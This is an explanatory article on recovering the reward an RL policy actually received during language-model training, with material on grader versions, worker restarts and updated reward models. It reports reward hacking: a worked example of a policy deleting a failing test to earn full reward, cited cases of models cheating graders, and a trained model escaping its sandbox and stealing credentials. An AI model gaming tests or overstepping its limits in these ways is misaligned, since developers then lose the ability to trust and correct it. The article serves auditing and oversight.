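# Reconstructing the reward a policy actually received during reinforcement learning training

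## What the training reward is and why it can be lost

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, a program or a second model gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models usually use this method after training the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text and then to imitate good example answers. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) explains that imitation raises the probability of words a demonstrator wrote, while reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of words the model produced itself.

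Training uses the reward for an attempt only briefly, but investigators may want it much later, when the finished system does something bad and they ask whether training rewarded that behavior. By then the reward may be missing from the logs, and the program that computed it may have changed.

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible outputs. An episode is one attempt by the policy at one task, from the prompt to the final output, including every tool call; many papers use the term "rollout". The environment consists of the task, the software the policy acts in, and the code that collects the result for grading. A grader is anything that turns an episode into a score. Graders include test suites, fixed rules, and reward models, which are neural networks that developers train, usually on human preferences, to score answers. A language-model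 grader is a general language model that scores an episode by following instructions or a rubric.

### From a transcript to a weight change

Suppose a date-handling library gets leap years wrong and the task is to fix it. The policy reads files, runs commands, edits the code and stops, and the training system saves a transcript. The developer samples several such episodes for the same prompt, called a group, so that they can be compared with each other. Verma's examples use groups of eight or sixteen, but four episodes are enough here.

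Two graders score each episode. A compile-and-test check returns 0 if the patched library does not compile, 0.5 if it compiles but fails a test, and 1 if every test passes. A language-model grader rates the clarity of the patch from 0 to 1. These are the component scores, and the combined reward is 0.9 times the compile-and-test score plus 0.1 times the clarity score. The numbers are invented, but the tiers follow the pattern in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), which trains on a layered reward of compile and semantic checks with a middle tier at 0.5.

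| Episode | Compile and tests | Clarity | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.49 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 | +0.02 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.49 |

The last column shows the advantage, which is an episode's reward minus a baseline, here the group's average reward of 0.51. Many methods also rescale this difference. The optimiser then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in A and C and lowers it for those in B and D, in proportion to the advantage. A cap keeps each step small; Verma puts the usual limit at a change of about 20 percent in each token's probability. The updated policy generates the next batch of episodes, and the loop repeats.

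Episode C failed a test, but training still pushed the policy slightly towards it because D lowered the average and the clarity grader gave C's patch a good score. B also failed a test, and training pushed the policy away from it. So the reward of a single episode doesn't show whether training encouraged it. If all four episodes had scored 1, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. Groups with zero advantages are common. Verma mentions a mathematics run, on a model with 32 billion parameters, that logged zero loss on 70 percent of its steps and learned steadily on the rest.

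### Four quantities with one name

People who ask what reward episode A got may have any of four quantities in mind.

They may mean what the developer wanted, a real repair of the leap-year bug made by fair means, but no program computes this. Verma writes that "the reward you wrote is rarely the reward you meant", and supports this with the example of a search agent whose training score stayed at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. A policy can also reach a good result in a way the developer didn't want. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) asked three Claude models to replace a leaked password-like key without opening certain files that held other secrets. The model opened one of these files in 11 of 24 episodes. A grader that checked only the final state of the system would have missed all 11 cases.

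"The reward" may mean what the grading code would return if someone ran it on the transcript today. This is a re-score, and it is the right measure for some purposes. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) assigns one reward to each training run, then compares the same saved answers under different scorers to find out how far an apparent gain depends on the scorer. (GRPO, group relative policy optimization, compares each episode with its group.) Such a comparison measures the finished policy and is not evidence of what the optimiser received during the run.

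The historical reward is what the code returned at the time, errors included. If a broken test gave an episode a reward of 1, its historical reward is 1, even if a working test would have given it less. An investigator usually has to recover this value.

Finally, the policy update uses the advantage rather than the reward itself, and the advantage can change while the reward stays the same. In *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a system for training models on operations research problems, the trainer may use a stored answer in up to four successive updates. It recalculates the answer's advantage against the current policy before each reuse, so one fixed correctness score can lead to several different updates. Updates can also be discarded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company threw away three days of a training run after it saw signs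 of reward hacking, meaning that the model was earning reward without doing the task as intended. Episodes from those three days had rewards and advantages, but the run resumed from an earlier checkpoint, which discarded their updates.

### The historical reward as a function

One expression covers everything that went into the number:

$$r_{\text{hist}} = R(e,\, v,\, x,\, s,\, u)$$

Here $e$ is the episode; $v$ is the version of the grader, or of all the graders and the rule that combines them; $x$ is the input the grader received; $s$ is the state of the environment at the moment of grading; and $u$ is a random draw. A re-score uses the original $e$, if it was stored, and whatever values the other four have at the time of re-scoring.

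The first problem is storage, because transcripts are large. Verma advises logging every evaluation episode but only a sample of training episodes if the volume gets too high. This is sensible, but it means that some of the episodes that shaped the policy leave no transcript.

The version $v$ can change during a run. *RARE* (2026) trains a policy to write scripts and replaces rubric criteria as it goes. It re-scored 3,336 sets of eight scripts that had all earned full credit, and in 78.2 percent of the sets the scripts no longer tied under the replacement criteria. An investigator who had only the later criteria would find score differences between scripts that had tied under the earlier ones. In *EvoRS* (2026), an AI agent redesigns the reward system during training by diagnosing faults, building candidate versions and comparing how they score. A published copy of a grader is also not a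 safe substitute for the one in use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's internal grader for one cybersecurity evaluation lacked a check that the public version had.

The input $x$ often contains only part of the episode, which is easy to overlook. In veRL, a widely used training framework, Verma found that the reward function frequently receives the text of the answer and the reference solution but no structured record of tool calls. The opposite mistake, giving the reward function text it was not meant to see, is more troubling. Developers try to keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, away from the reward, since penalising it could teach the model to hide its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an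 error that exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three Claude models before anyone noticed. Anyone who re-scored those episodes according to the intended design would leave out text that the reward code had received.

Both $s$ and $u$ can change the reward. A missing software package or a full disk can make a correct patch fail, and the failure disappears once an engineer repairs the machine. A language-model grader that samples its verdict can return 0.8 on one call and 0.6 on the next.

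Four causes of loss recur in practice:

- Developers retrain reward models during a run and may keep only the latest weights, which removes $v$.
- Graders vary from call to call, so that $u$ is gone unless someone logged the result.
- Training code adds up several reward sources. Each has its own version, input and random draw, and a logged total of 0.53 does not reveal which source contributed what unless the weights survive too.
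- Engineers repair faulty environments, which replaces $s$. During a freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments in its production mix and put them back only once fixed.

Ghosh's environments show how to avoid losing the reward. A process outside the policy's reach signs every command and network request as it happens, and the reward is a deterministic function of that signed record. Anyone with the record and the matching version of the task can recompute the reward. The scheme requires three extra software containers per episode and, as published, does not support learned graders, which cause much of the problem.

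### Episode A, re-scored

Suppose that in episode A, the policy deleted the leap-year test and wrote a tidy patch that left the leap-year bug unfixed. All remaining tests passed. The historical reward was 1.00, and the episode's advantage was the largest in its group.

Two months later an engineer notices the trick and changes the environment so that any edit to a test file sets the combined reward to 0. Users later complain that the released model deletes tests. An investigator pulls episode A from storage, runs the current grader on it, and gets 0. The group's average falls from 0.51 to 0.26, A's advantage goes from +0.49 to −0.26, and B's rises from −0.02 to +0.23 although nothing about B has changed. Training actually rewarded the deletion of tests more than anything else in the group, but an investigator using the recomputed figures would conclude that training discouraged it.

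The 0 is the score the current grader would give, not the reward the policy received in training. Confusing the two is more likely in a well-maintained environment, because engineers fix the faults that policies exploit. While checking graders, Ghosh found a real case of this kind, in which a scripted cheat that wrote a secret key backwards into a file scored 1 until Ghosh extended the scan to catch it. Some honest work had also scored 0 before the fix, and a re-score would now credit it with a reward it never received.

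### What depends on the answer

A developer who learns that training rewarded a bad behaviour can repair the grader, look for other episodes where the policy exploited the same fault, and perhaps go back to an earlier checkpoint. If training did not reward the behaviour, that work is wasted because the behaviour has another cause.

Rewarding cheating can affect more than the single behaviour that was rewarded. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint they started from never launched an unauthorised attack. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy, so ordinary testing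 could easily have passed it. This makes the reward record more valuable, because it may contain evidence that is missing from the model's everyday behaviour. After its own security incident, OpenAI reviewed training episodes and concluded that one run had reinforced increasingly complex cheating.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a more harmless habit, in which its models had begun to fill their answers with goblins and gremlins. The company compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained these words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality stood out, scoring the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. OpenAI removed that signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. OpenAI does not say whether the scores came from training logs or from a later run of the grader. The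 difference probably matters little for a strong and consistent preference, but it could determine the result for a weak one.

Without rewards for individual episodes, investigators have to infer from behaviour what training rewarded. Anthropic did this when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. It looked for the origin of one model's biased reasoning in that model's training and found no definitive root cause. It noted that the rate of such reasoning did not rise over training, which suggested that the environments did not directly encourage it. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the rate could also have stayed flat if some environments rewarded the reasoning while others penalised it. Investigators would need episode-level rewards to distinguish the two explanations.

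Training can also produce a behaviour that it never directly rewarded. The goblins spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward did not apply. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an older game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. An investigator who recovered all of the agent's rewards would find no errors in them.

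## Choosing what to recover and dating every change to the reward

An investigator who wants to know whether training rewarded deleting tests must first decide which number to recover. It could be the reward of one episode, that episode's position in its group, or the average reward of all the episodes in which the policy deleted a test. Each requires different records and tolerates a different amount of error.

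### How exact the answer has to be

The reward of a single episode is the hardest target to recover. An investigator needs it when the question concerns one event, such as the first time the policy deleted a test and got full marks. With only one episode, errors do not average out. The best record is a logged reward for that episode. Without one, the investigator needs the value of every argument of $R(e, v, x, s, u)$ at the time the grader ran.

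Even so, a partial record can be enough. Suppose the compile-and-test scores for the leap-year group survive but the clarity scores don't. Clarity has a weight of 0.1, so episode A's combined reward was between 0.90 and 1.00, B's and C's were between 0.45 and 0.55, and D's was at most 0.10. A therefore came first, with an advantage of at least +0.375. This is enough to answer the question about deleted tests, but not to determine whether C's advantage, which was actually +0.02, was positive or negative.

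The ranking within a group is often closer to what the optimiser used than the raw reward is. An error that shifts every reward in the group equally doesn't change the ranking. For example, if a later clarity grader gives every patch 0.2 more, the order and the advantages stay the same. But using the ranking requires a list of the episodes the trainer compared, which may differ from the list it sampled. If an episode was filtered out before the comparison, its reward can be logged correctly and still have had no effect on the policy. The training system in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) has an optional filter that removes all the episodes for a prompt when one of them is too old. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language-model agents in 147 environments, using groups of 16. They dropped groups whose rewards were all equal, and in several environments they also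 excluded episodes that earned nothing.

An average over a run tolerates more error in each re-score. If each re-score is off by about 0.2 in a random direction, the average over 400 episodes is off by about $0.2/\sqrt{400} = 0.01$. A sample of transcripts is enough, provided that nobody chose them by their reward. Averaging doesn't shrink errors that lean one way, and the worst of these depend on the behaviour itself. For example, the repaired leap-year environment gives 0 to every episode with an edited test, so re-scoring 10,000 of them would produce a precise but completely wrong average. The comparison should also hold the task fixed, because a policy may cheat more on hard tasks, where all rewards are low.

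How precisely the investigator must date changes also depends on the target. Misdating a change by 20 steps hardly affects an average over several thousand steps, but it can reverse the answer for an episode that falls within those 20 steps.

### Building the reward history

The reward history is a dated list of every change to anything that could affect the reward, mapped to the episodes it affected. This includes much more than the reward function. During the Avalon-M1 run, engineers merged 305 fixes to environment code and also changed the shared development kit, the sandbox platform and the software around the agents. One change to the development kit stopped environments from regrading repeat submissions. It reached 48 environments, each of which had to adopt a new release to get it. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for training environments, distributes each one as a package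 with declared dependencies. If a declaration doesn't specify an exact version, a grader can change without a commit to its own code.

Scheduled changes are also easy to miss. Zarov and colleagues raised the episode time limit at every step, from 2 hours at the start to just over 5 hours at step 200, and the reward was whatever the agents had earned when time ran out. The same slow work could therefore score more late in the run than early on, even with identical code. The schedule is in the configuration, and the commit history would not show the limit changing.

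No single record covers all of this. The table ranks the usual records from most to least reliable for dating a change. Records written automatically during grading rank above records of what someone intended.

| Record | What it can establish | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Job and event logs | Which process graded an episode, and when | They may omit the version that the process had loaded |
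| Configuration files | Weights, thresholds and schedules at launch | Later overrides may not appear |
| Container images (packaged copies of a program and its dependencies) | The code and packages on a worker | One label can point to different images over time |
| Reward-model checkpoints | Which weights existed at a given time | The grader may have loaded other weights |
| Code commits | The exact change and its earliest likely date | A worker may have started using it much later, or never |
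| Dashboards | A jump in average reward that needs an explanation | The policy's own progress also moves the average |
| Staff messages | Reasons, and manual changes that nobody committed | People misremember dates and versions |

Some of these records rank higher when they are kept well. *FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies each run by a manifest of cryptographic fingerprints, which makes later changes to a file detectable. It also records the resolved configuration (the settings after all defaults and overrides are applied), the code commit, and a "dirty flag" that shows whether the code had uncommitted edits at launch. Without that flag, a commit identifier can point to code that never ran. The evidence bundle deliberately leaves out model weights, so a similar bundle for a run with a learned grader would identify the grader without letting anyone run it. For container images,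 COE 332's *Deployment Environment*, a page of university course notes, recommends giving the image the same label as the code release and avoiding the label "latest".

Although the table ranks sources for dating changes, it often makes sense to start at the bottom when looking for them. A message such as "restarted the graders, disk was full" may be the only trace of a change that affected thousands of rewards, and a jump on a dashboard shows the investigator where to look. The logs can then supply the time. Zarov and colleagues followed this order when they audited their run every one to three days, searching extracted records for suspicious patterns and then confirming each finding in the raw event logs before acting on it.

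### Merge date and effective date

Merging a change adds it to the shared code, but the change affects no reward until a worker (a process that runs environments or graders) loads it.

Several steps separate a commit from its use in training. Osmosis' *GitHub Integration*, the documentation for a commercial training platform, describes these steps. A developer pushes code, GitHub notifies the platform, and the platform pulls the code, scans it and makes the reward functions and rubrics available to training runs. The platform keeps a separate history of these synchronisations, which can fail because of a missing dependency or a syntax error. If one fails, the fix has a commit date in the repository but does not change the reward used in training.

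Workers that stay busy for hours add more delay. The Avalon-M1 system sends all requests from one session to the same environment container, which preserves the agents' work between tool calls. A session that began before a fix would probably finish on the old code, possibly hours later, while newer sessions ran on the new code. The same lag affects the policy's weights. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026), a worker can't switch to the new policy until its episodes end, so workers with long episodes switch later.

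### A fix merged at step 400

Suppose the engineer in the leap-year example notices the trick during training and merges the same fix at step 400, where a step is one policy update. Operators then restart four workers, at steps 405, 410, 415 and 420. After each restart, a new process takes the new episodes, and the old process runs until its remaining episodes end. In each of the four episodes below, the policy deletes the test and writes the same tidy patch as in episode A.

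| Episode | Worker and its restart | Start | Grading | Rule that the grader had loaded | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Worker 1, step 405 | 398 | 402 | Old | 1.00 |
| F | Worker 1, step 405 | 406 | 408 | New | 0 |
| G | Worker 4, step 420 | 406 | 408 | Old | 1.00 |
| H | Worker 1, step 405 | 404 | 423 | Old | 1.00 |

An investigator who applies the new rule to everything graded from step 400 onwards gets E, G and H wrong. Moving the cutoff to step 420, when the last worker restarted, gets F and H wrong. No cutoff can work, because F and G started and finished at the same steps and received opposite rewards.

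The opposite error is also possible. If a separate service does the grading and has already restarted, an episode that began at step 398 and ended at step 412 gets 0 under a rule that didn't exist when it began. The reward depends on which version the grading process had loaded when it ran.

A single group can contain both versions. For example, a group might contain B, D and two identical test-deleting episodes, one on a restarted worker and one on an old worker. Their rewards are 0.49, 0.02, 0 and 1.00, which average 0.38. The test-deleting episode on the restarted worker then has an advantage of −0.38 and the one on the old worker has +0.62, so one update pushes the policy both away from the behaviour and towards it. Re-scoring the whole group with either version would hide this.

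Steps are also a poor unit because one episode can span several of them. *DORA* (2026) distinguishes synchronous training, in which a step waits for every episode of the previous step, from asynchronous training, which removes that wait to keep hardware from sitting idle. In *MOLT* (2026), an asynchronous system, one episode finishes in seconds while another waits minutes for a tool, and an episode can continue under new policy weights halfway through. Such an episode can begin at one step, be scored by the grader at another and be used by the trainer at a third. A note that a fix "took effect at step 410" could refer to any of the three.

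Developers therefore have to record versions for each episode. They already do this for the policy, because the update depends on how probable each token was under the policy that produced it. The system in *Motif 3* (2026) tags every episode with its policy version and the training step that may use it. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version record for every token. Developers could record the grader version in the same place.

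Where nobody did so, the investigator has to join the records by hand, linking each episode to the process that graded it, that process to its start time and container image, and the image to a commit. If a link is missing, listing every version the process could have loaded is safer than picking the most likely one.

### Four grades of recovered value

Each value that comes out of this work should carry one of four grades:

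- **Recorded:** a log from the time of training contains the value.
- **Recomputed:** someone has run the original grader on the original input, in the original state, and reproduced the value exactly.
- **Estimated:** someone has inferred the value and can give the size of the likely error.
- **Lost:** the surviving evidence can't narrow the value enough to answer the question.

The first two grades are worth keeping apart because re-running a learned grader can give a different score from the original. Token probabilities have a similar problem. The system in *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) stores the probability with which the policy sampled each token because a later calculation may give a different number. Even the software that trains the model and the software that generates its text can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

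The reward can be recomputed exactly under favourable conditions. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) trained policies on two small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, then replayed the environments and checked the logs' hash chains. Each entry in a hash chain contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so later tampering can be detected. Exact recomputation is much harder for a coding agent with network access and a language-model grader.

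An investigator can assign the grade in five steps:

1. Look for the value in a log from the time. If it belongs to this episode and to the right stage of the calculation (before or after penalties, for instance), it is recorded.
2. Otherwise, list the grader versions that could have scored the episode. If there are several, run them all. When they agree, the exact date of the change no longer matters. In the example above, the old and new rules differ only for episodes that edit a test file.
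3. Check that the grader's input, the environment's state and any random draw survive. If they do, and the re-run matches surviving rewards for comparable episodes, the value is recomputed.
4. If something is missing or the versions disagree, work out what limits the evidence still sets. If those limits are narrow enough for the target, the value is estimated, and the limits belong next to it.
5. If the remaining possibilities support opposite answers, the value is lost for that purpose.

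Each value has its own grade, rather than one grade covering the whole run. If an unknown worker scored an episode with a deleted test at step 408, the episode's reward was either 0 or 1.00, so it is lost. But one worker in four had restarted by then, so the average reward over many such episodes was about 0.75 if the workers were equally busy. A combined reward can also be better known than its worst component. If A's clarity score is lost and its test score is recomputed, the combined reward is estimated at 0.90 to 1.00.

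### Testing Reward Reports as a history

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposed a six-part document that designers keep up to date while a system is in use. The first part gives basic details, including the period in which the reward function is active. The second covers the goal, the metrics inside and outside the reward, and known failures such as reward hacking. The third covers the people and institutions the system affects. The fourth, on implementation, covers how the designers scaled the terms of the reward, how they measure each one and whether the measurements stayed consistent over time. The fifth covers evaluation, and the sixth is a maintenance plan with a change log of what the designers updated, when and why. Gilbert and colleagues regard the change log as the main difference from other machine learning documentation.

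They designed the template for public accountability, so recovering rewards is not a job it was built for. Their completed examples still show how far a careful change log can take an investigator. One describes a hypothetical system that smooths traffic on a California freeway, and it gives the reward in full:

$$r(t) = \lVert v_{\text{des}} \rVert - \lVert v_{\text{des}} - v(t) \rVert - \alpha \sum_i \max[h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0]$$

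The system earns a constant amount for each moment without a collision. It loses reward when traffic departs from the desired speed $v_{\text{des}}$ of 25 metres per second, or when a controlled vehicle $i$ follows another with a gap $h_i$ of less than one second. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.1. Anyone with the logged speeds and gaps could recompute a reward, but the report does not include them. An entry for 14 February 2021 records that the designers lengthened the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres because the deployed system had done worse than the simulation predicted. The entry does not identify the training episodes that used the shorter road.

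The MovieLens example uses the film recommendation site's real history from 1997 to 2015. From version 4.0, the site's ranking score, which the report treats as the reward, was 0.9 times a film's normalised predicted rating plus 0.1 times its normalised popularity over the previous ten days. Earlier versions ignored popularity. The change log's entry for version 4.0, dated only "November 2014", covers the new interface and the choice of recommender models but omits the new formula, which appears elsewhere in the report. Someone who built a reward history from the change log alone would miss the most important change to the reward. In a third example, on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, the section on how the reward is measured is blank.

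In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) identify a different gap in Reward Reports, which don't track a system's performance on key metrics over time. They propose adding standard benchmarks and sorted user feedback, so that the document becomes a series of snapshots. This would help people follow a deployed system but would not recover the reward one episode received.

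A Reward Report is still worth reading early because it may explain why the designers made a change, which commits often leave out. To turn its change log into a reward history, the investigator has to add which workers loaded each change, when each worker began using it, and which episodes they graded with it.

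## Reward models that were updated during training

When the grader is a reward model, its version $v$ is a checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights at one point in training. If developers keep training the reward model while the policy learns from it, the same answer can earn different scores at step 100 and step 200, and no commit or configuration change will record the update. To recompute a score, an investigator needs the checkpoint that produced it. The way developers updated the model determines how many checkpoints the investigator needs and what else must have been saved.

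### Why developers retrain a reward model mid-run

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers written by the policy before reinforcement learning begins. A person picks the better answer in each pair, and training adjusts the reward model until the gap between its two scores predicts the choice:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

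Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards answers unlike the ones in those pairs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that collecting more of the original pairs doesn't solve this. A reward model can only approximate human preferences, and training makes the approximation best for the answers in its data. Even with unlimited pairs from the starting policy, the fit is generally optimal only for the first policy update. After that, the scores can keep rising while the human-judged quality of the answers stalls or falls.

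In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward predictor on human comparisons of video game clips one to two seconds long. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which produced endless volleys. Their main method therefore kept collecting comparisons and retraining the predictor throughout the run. Policy training, comparison collection and predictor training ran in parallel, so the reward at any moment depended on which predictor weights had reached the policy's process. Robotics developers still retrain reward models for the same reason. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes *RLER*, a training scheme that periodically updates a robot's reward model on the policy's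 latest attempts so that the model covers new behaviour.

A later version of the reward model isn't necessarily more accurate. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses the loop in which the policy produces the data for the next reward model. If the policy has found a type of bad answer that scores well, retraining the reward model on those answers can reinforce its error. The final checkpoint is therefore a poor stand-in for what the developers wanted, as well as for the rewards that earlier episodes received.

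### One reward model for the run, or one per round

A frozen reward model is the easiest case. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compare several update schedules on a language model with nine billion parameters, using a larger model to simulate human choices. In the offline schedule, they gather all the choices, fit the reward model, and only then train the policy. Fitting produces many checkpoints, but the policy's rewards all come from the final one, so an investigator needs only that one. They scale the policy update by the predicted probability that one answer beats another, minus one half, so recomputing this number requires both answers.

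In the periodic schedule, Asghari and colleagues reset both the reward model and the policy to their initial weights every 400 batches of 64 prompts, and refit the reward model on all the choices gathered so far. This saves the investigator a lot of work, because the final policy contains updates from the last round only. Earlier reward models affect it indirectly, by shaping the policies whose answers go into the later choice data.

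More often, each round continues training the policy from the previous one, so reconstructing its rewards requires every round's reward model. Ackermann and colleagues replace the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also subtract a penalty that grows with the policy's distance from a reference model, and at each switch the policy from the end of the previous round becomes the new reference. In a summarisation experiment with one training run per variant, changing the reference while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the full method with three rounds reached 71.7 percent. A reward history that lists only the reward models would therefore omit a change with a large effect. Recomputing the penalised reward requires each round's reference policy. Recomputing the advantage also requires the value function, a network that predicts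 the expected reward and serves as the baseline. Ackermann and colleagues reset this network at each switch.

The round number on a reward model checkpoint can also be misleading. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) rank the current policy's answers with the previous round's reward model, train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then update the reward model. A checkpoint labelled "round 2" may therefore be the reward model produced at the end of round 2, which scored none of that round's training answers. Because the policy update depends only on which answer was preferred and not on the size of the score gap, a surviving list of preferred and rejected answers can replace the checkpoint.

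### A new version at every batch

In their online schedule, Asghari and colleagues update the reward model after each batch of 64 prompts, so a run with 20,000 human choices would produce about 312 versions. At two bytes per parameter, each version takes up about 18 gigabytes, and all of them take up about 5.6 terabytes. A large developer could afford to store them all, but few would do so by default.

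In each step, the policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, the simulator chooses between two of them, and the reward model trains on those choices. The updated reward model then scores the answers for the policy update. An investigator who uses the reward model checkpoint that was current when the policy wrote the answers will therefore be one version too early. This mistake can also change which answers appear in the training pairs, because the method forms some pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

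*ARCO* (2026), a method for training agents on multi-step tasks, uses the opposite order. Its evaluator scores the batch first, and then the evaluator and the policy train on it, so the right checkpoint is the one before the update. ARCO also trains the policy on task outcomes alone for the first few epochs, to give the evaluator time to catch up. A log might contain evaluator scores from those epochs even though they never affected the policy.

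*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVE, a method that scores every group of answers twice in one step. The old reward model first scores the answers to decide which are clear enough to use for its own training. After that training, the updated model scores the same answers again, and the policy learns from the second scores. If the code logs the first scores, the log will contain real scores, with the right episode and step, that the policy update never used. The filter that selects answers for reward model training removes those whose scores are close to the expected score for the prompt. It loosens over the run until it removes nothing, so working out which answers trained the reward model requires the step number.

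Developers who can't store every version of the reward model could store occasional checkpoints, together with the comparison data, its order and the optimiser's state. An investigator could then repeat the updates from the nearest earlier checkpoint. Small numerical differences between machines would probably build up over many updates, so the result needs checking before anyone grades it as recomputed.

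### Rewards that depend on the policy itself

The scores discussed so far depend on the answer's text and the reward model's weights. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that also uses the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes for each token. These hidden states are part of the input $x$ in $R(e, v, x, s, u)$, so two policies that wrote identical answers could receive different rewards.

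R2M first computes the usual summary of the answer, $H$, from a frozen language model. A small trainable module combines $H$ with the policy's hidden states to give a second summary, $\hat{H}$. The final score comes from a mixture whose weights depend on the training step $t$ and the total number of steps $T$:

$$H_{\text{fin}} = (1-\omega)\,\hat{H} + \omega H, \qquad \omega(t) = \max\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\tfrac{\pi t}{T} + \tfrac{1}{2},\ \Omega\right)$$

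At the start of training, $\omega$ is 1 and the hidden states have no effect. Their share grows during training until $\omega$ reaches the floor $\Omega$. Recomputing the reward exactly therefore requires the text, the hidden states, the module's weights, the step number and the planned length of the run, which may appear only in a configuration file.

The trainable part takes little storage. When the policy and reward model are both eight-billion-parameter Llama models, it has about 34 million parameters, or 67 megabytes at two bytes each. The hidden states for a 512-token answer take up about 4 megabytes, or roughly 215 gigabytes for the 51,200 answers in the dialogue experiment if all of them were that long. An investigator could instead regenerate the hidden states from the policy checkpoint that wrote the answer, if that checkpoint survives. Saved hidden states also need a label identifying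 their version, because R2M computes the reward from the earlier ones, then replaces them during the policy update and uses the newer ones to train the reward model.

Huang and colleagues' results indicate how wrong a re-score with the final version could be. They tested the reward model on held-out preference pairs before and after training, and its accuracy rose from 68.3 to 77.4 percent with one policy and from 69.2 to 78.6 percent with another. The model must therefore have reversed its ranking of at least 9 percent of the pairs, and more if it also became wrong about some pairs it had ranked correctly.

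Shi and colleagues describe "self-rewarding" methods, in which the policy evaluates its own answers without a separate reward model. Every policy update therefore also changes the grader, so the checkpoint to keep is the policy that judged the answers. *DCRL* (2026) starts its reward model as a copy of the policy and changes both the reward model's weights and part of its rubric from one epoch to the next, so each saved set of weights needs its matching rubric.

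A model that uses the same weights to generate and judge outputs can change quickly during training. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained one small set of added weights to write, compare and repair programs. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the model's outputs after five iterations were about 34 times as far from the original model's as in a run that only trained it to write programs. The reward came from unit tests, so the drift didn't affect it, and the test code is enough to recompute it. If the same weights had supplied the reward, the grader would have drifted too.

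A small log is sometimes enough to recompute rewards without a large checkpoint. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) describes Co-Rewarding, in which a slowly moving average of past policies answers each question several times. The most common answer becomes the reference, and the policy earns 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. Reproducing the reference would require the averaged weights and the random draws, but anyone who logged the reference answer, often just a number, can recompute every reward without a model.

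| How the reward model changed | What must survive for exact recomputation |
|---|---|
| Frozen | The finished checkpoint |
| Replaced between rounds | The checkpoint that scored each round, and each round's reference policy if the reward includes a distance penalty |
| Updated at every batch | Every version that scored a batch, and the order of scoring and updating within a step |
| Dependent on the policy | The matching reward weights and the policy's hidden states; with shared weights, the policy checkpoint that did the judging |

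### Two versions with different winners

Suppose the policy wrote four answers to one prompt, and we can't tell from the surviving records which of two reward model versions scored them. The baseline is again the group average.

| Answer | Old score | Old advantage | New score | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2.1 | +1.00 | 1.1 | +0.23 |
| K | 1.8 | +0.70 | 1.9 | +1.03 |
| L | 0.4 | −0.70 | 0.3 | −0.58 |
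| M | 0.1 | −1.00 | 0.2 | −0.68 |

J wins under the old version and K wins under the new one. Asghari and colleagues use a pairwise signal. Without the small constant they add to it, comparing J with K gives J $\sigma(0.3) - 0.5 = +0.07$ under the old version and $\sigma(-0.8) - 0.5 = -0.19$ under the new one. A method that trained only on the best and worst answers would reinforce J under the old version and not train on it under the new one.

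If the new version had added 5 to every old score, no comparison or advantage would have changed, as with the clarity grader that gave every patch 0.2 more. Such shifts are common between versions because the training formula above constrains only the differences between scores. A large jump in the average score may therefore be harmless, whereas in the table the winner changes even though the average moves by only about 0.2.

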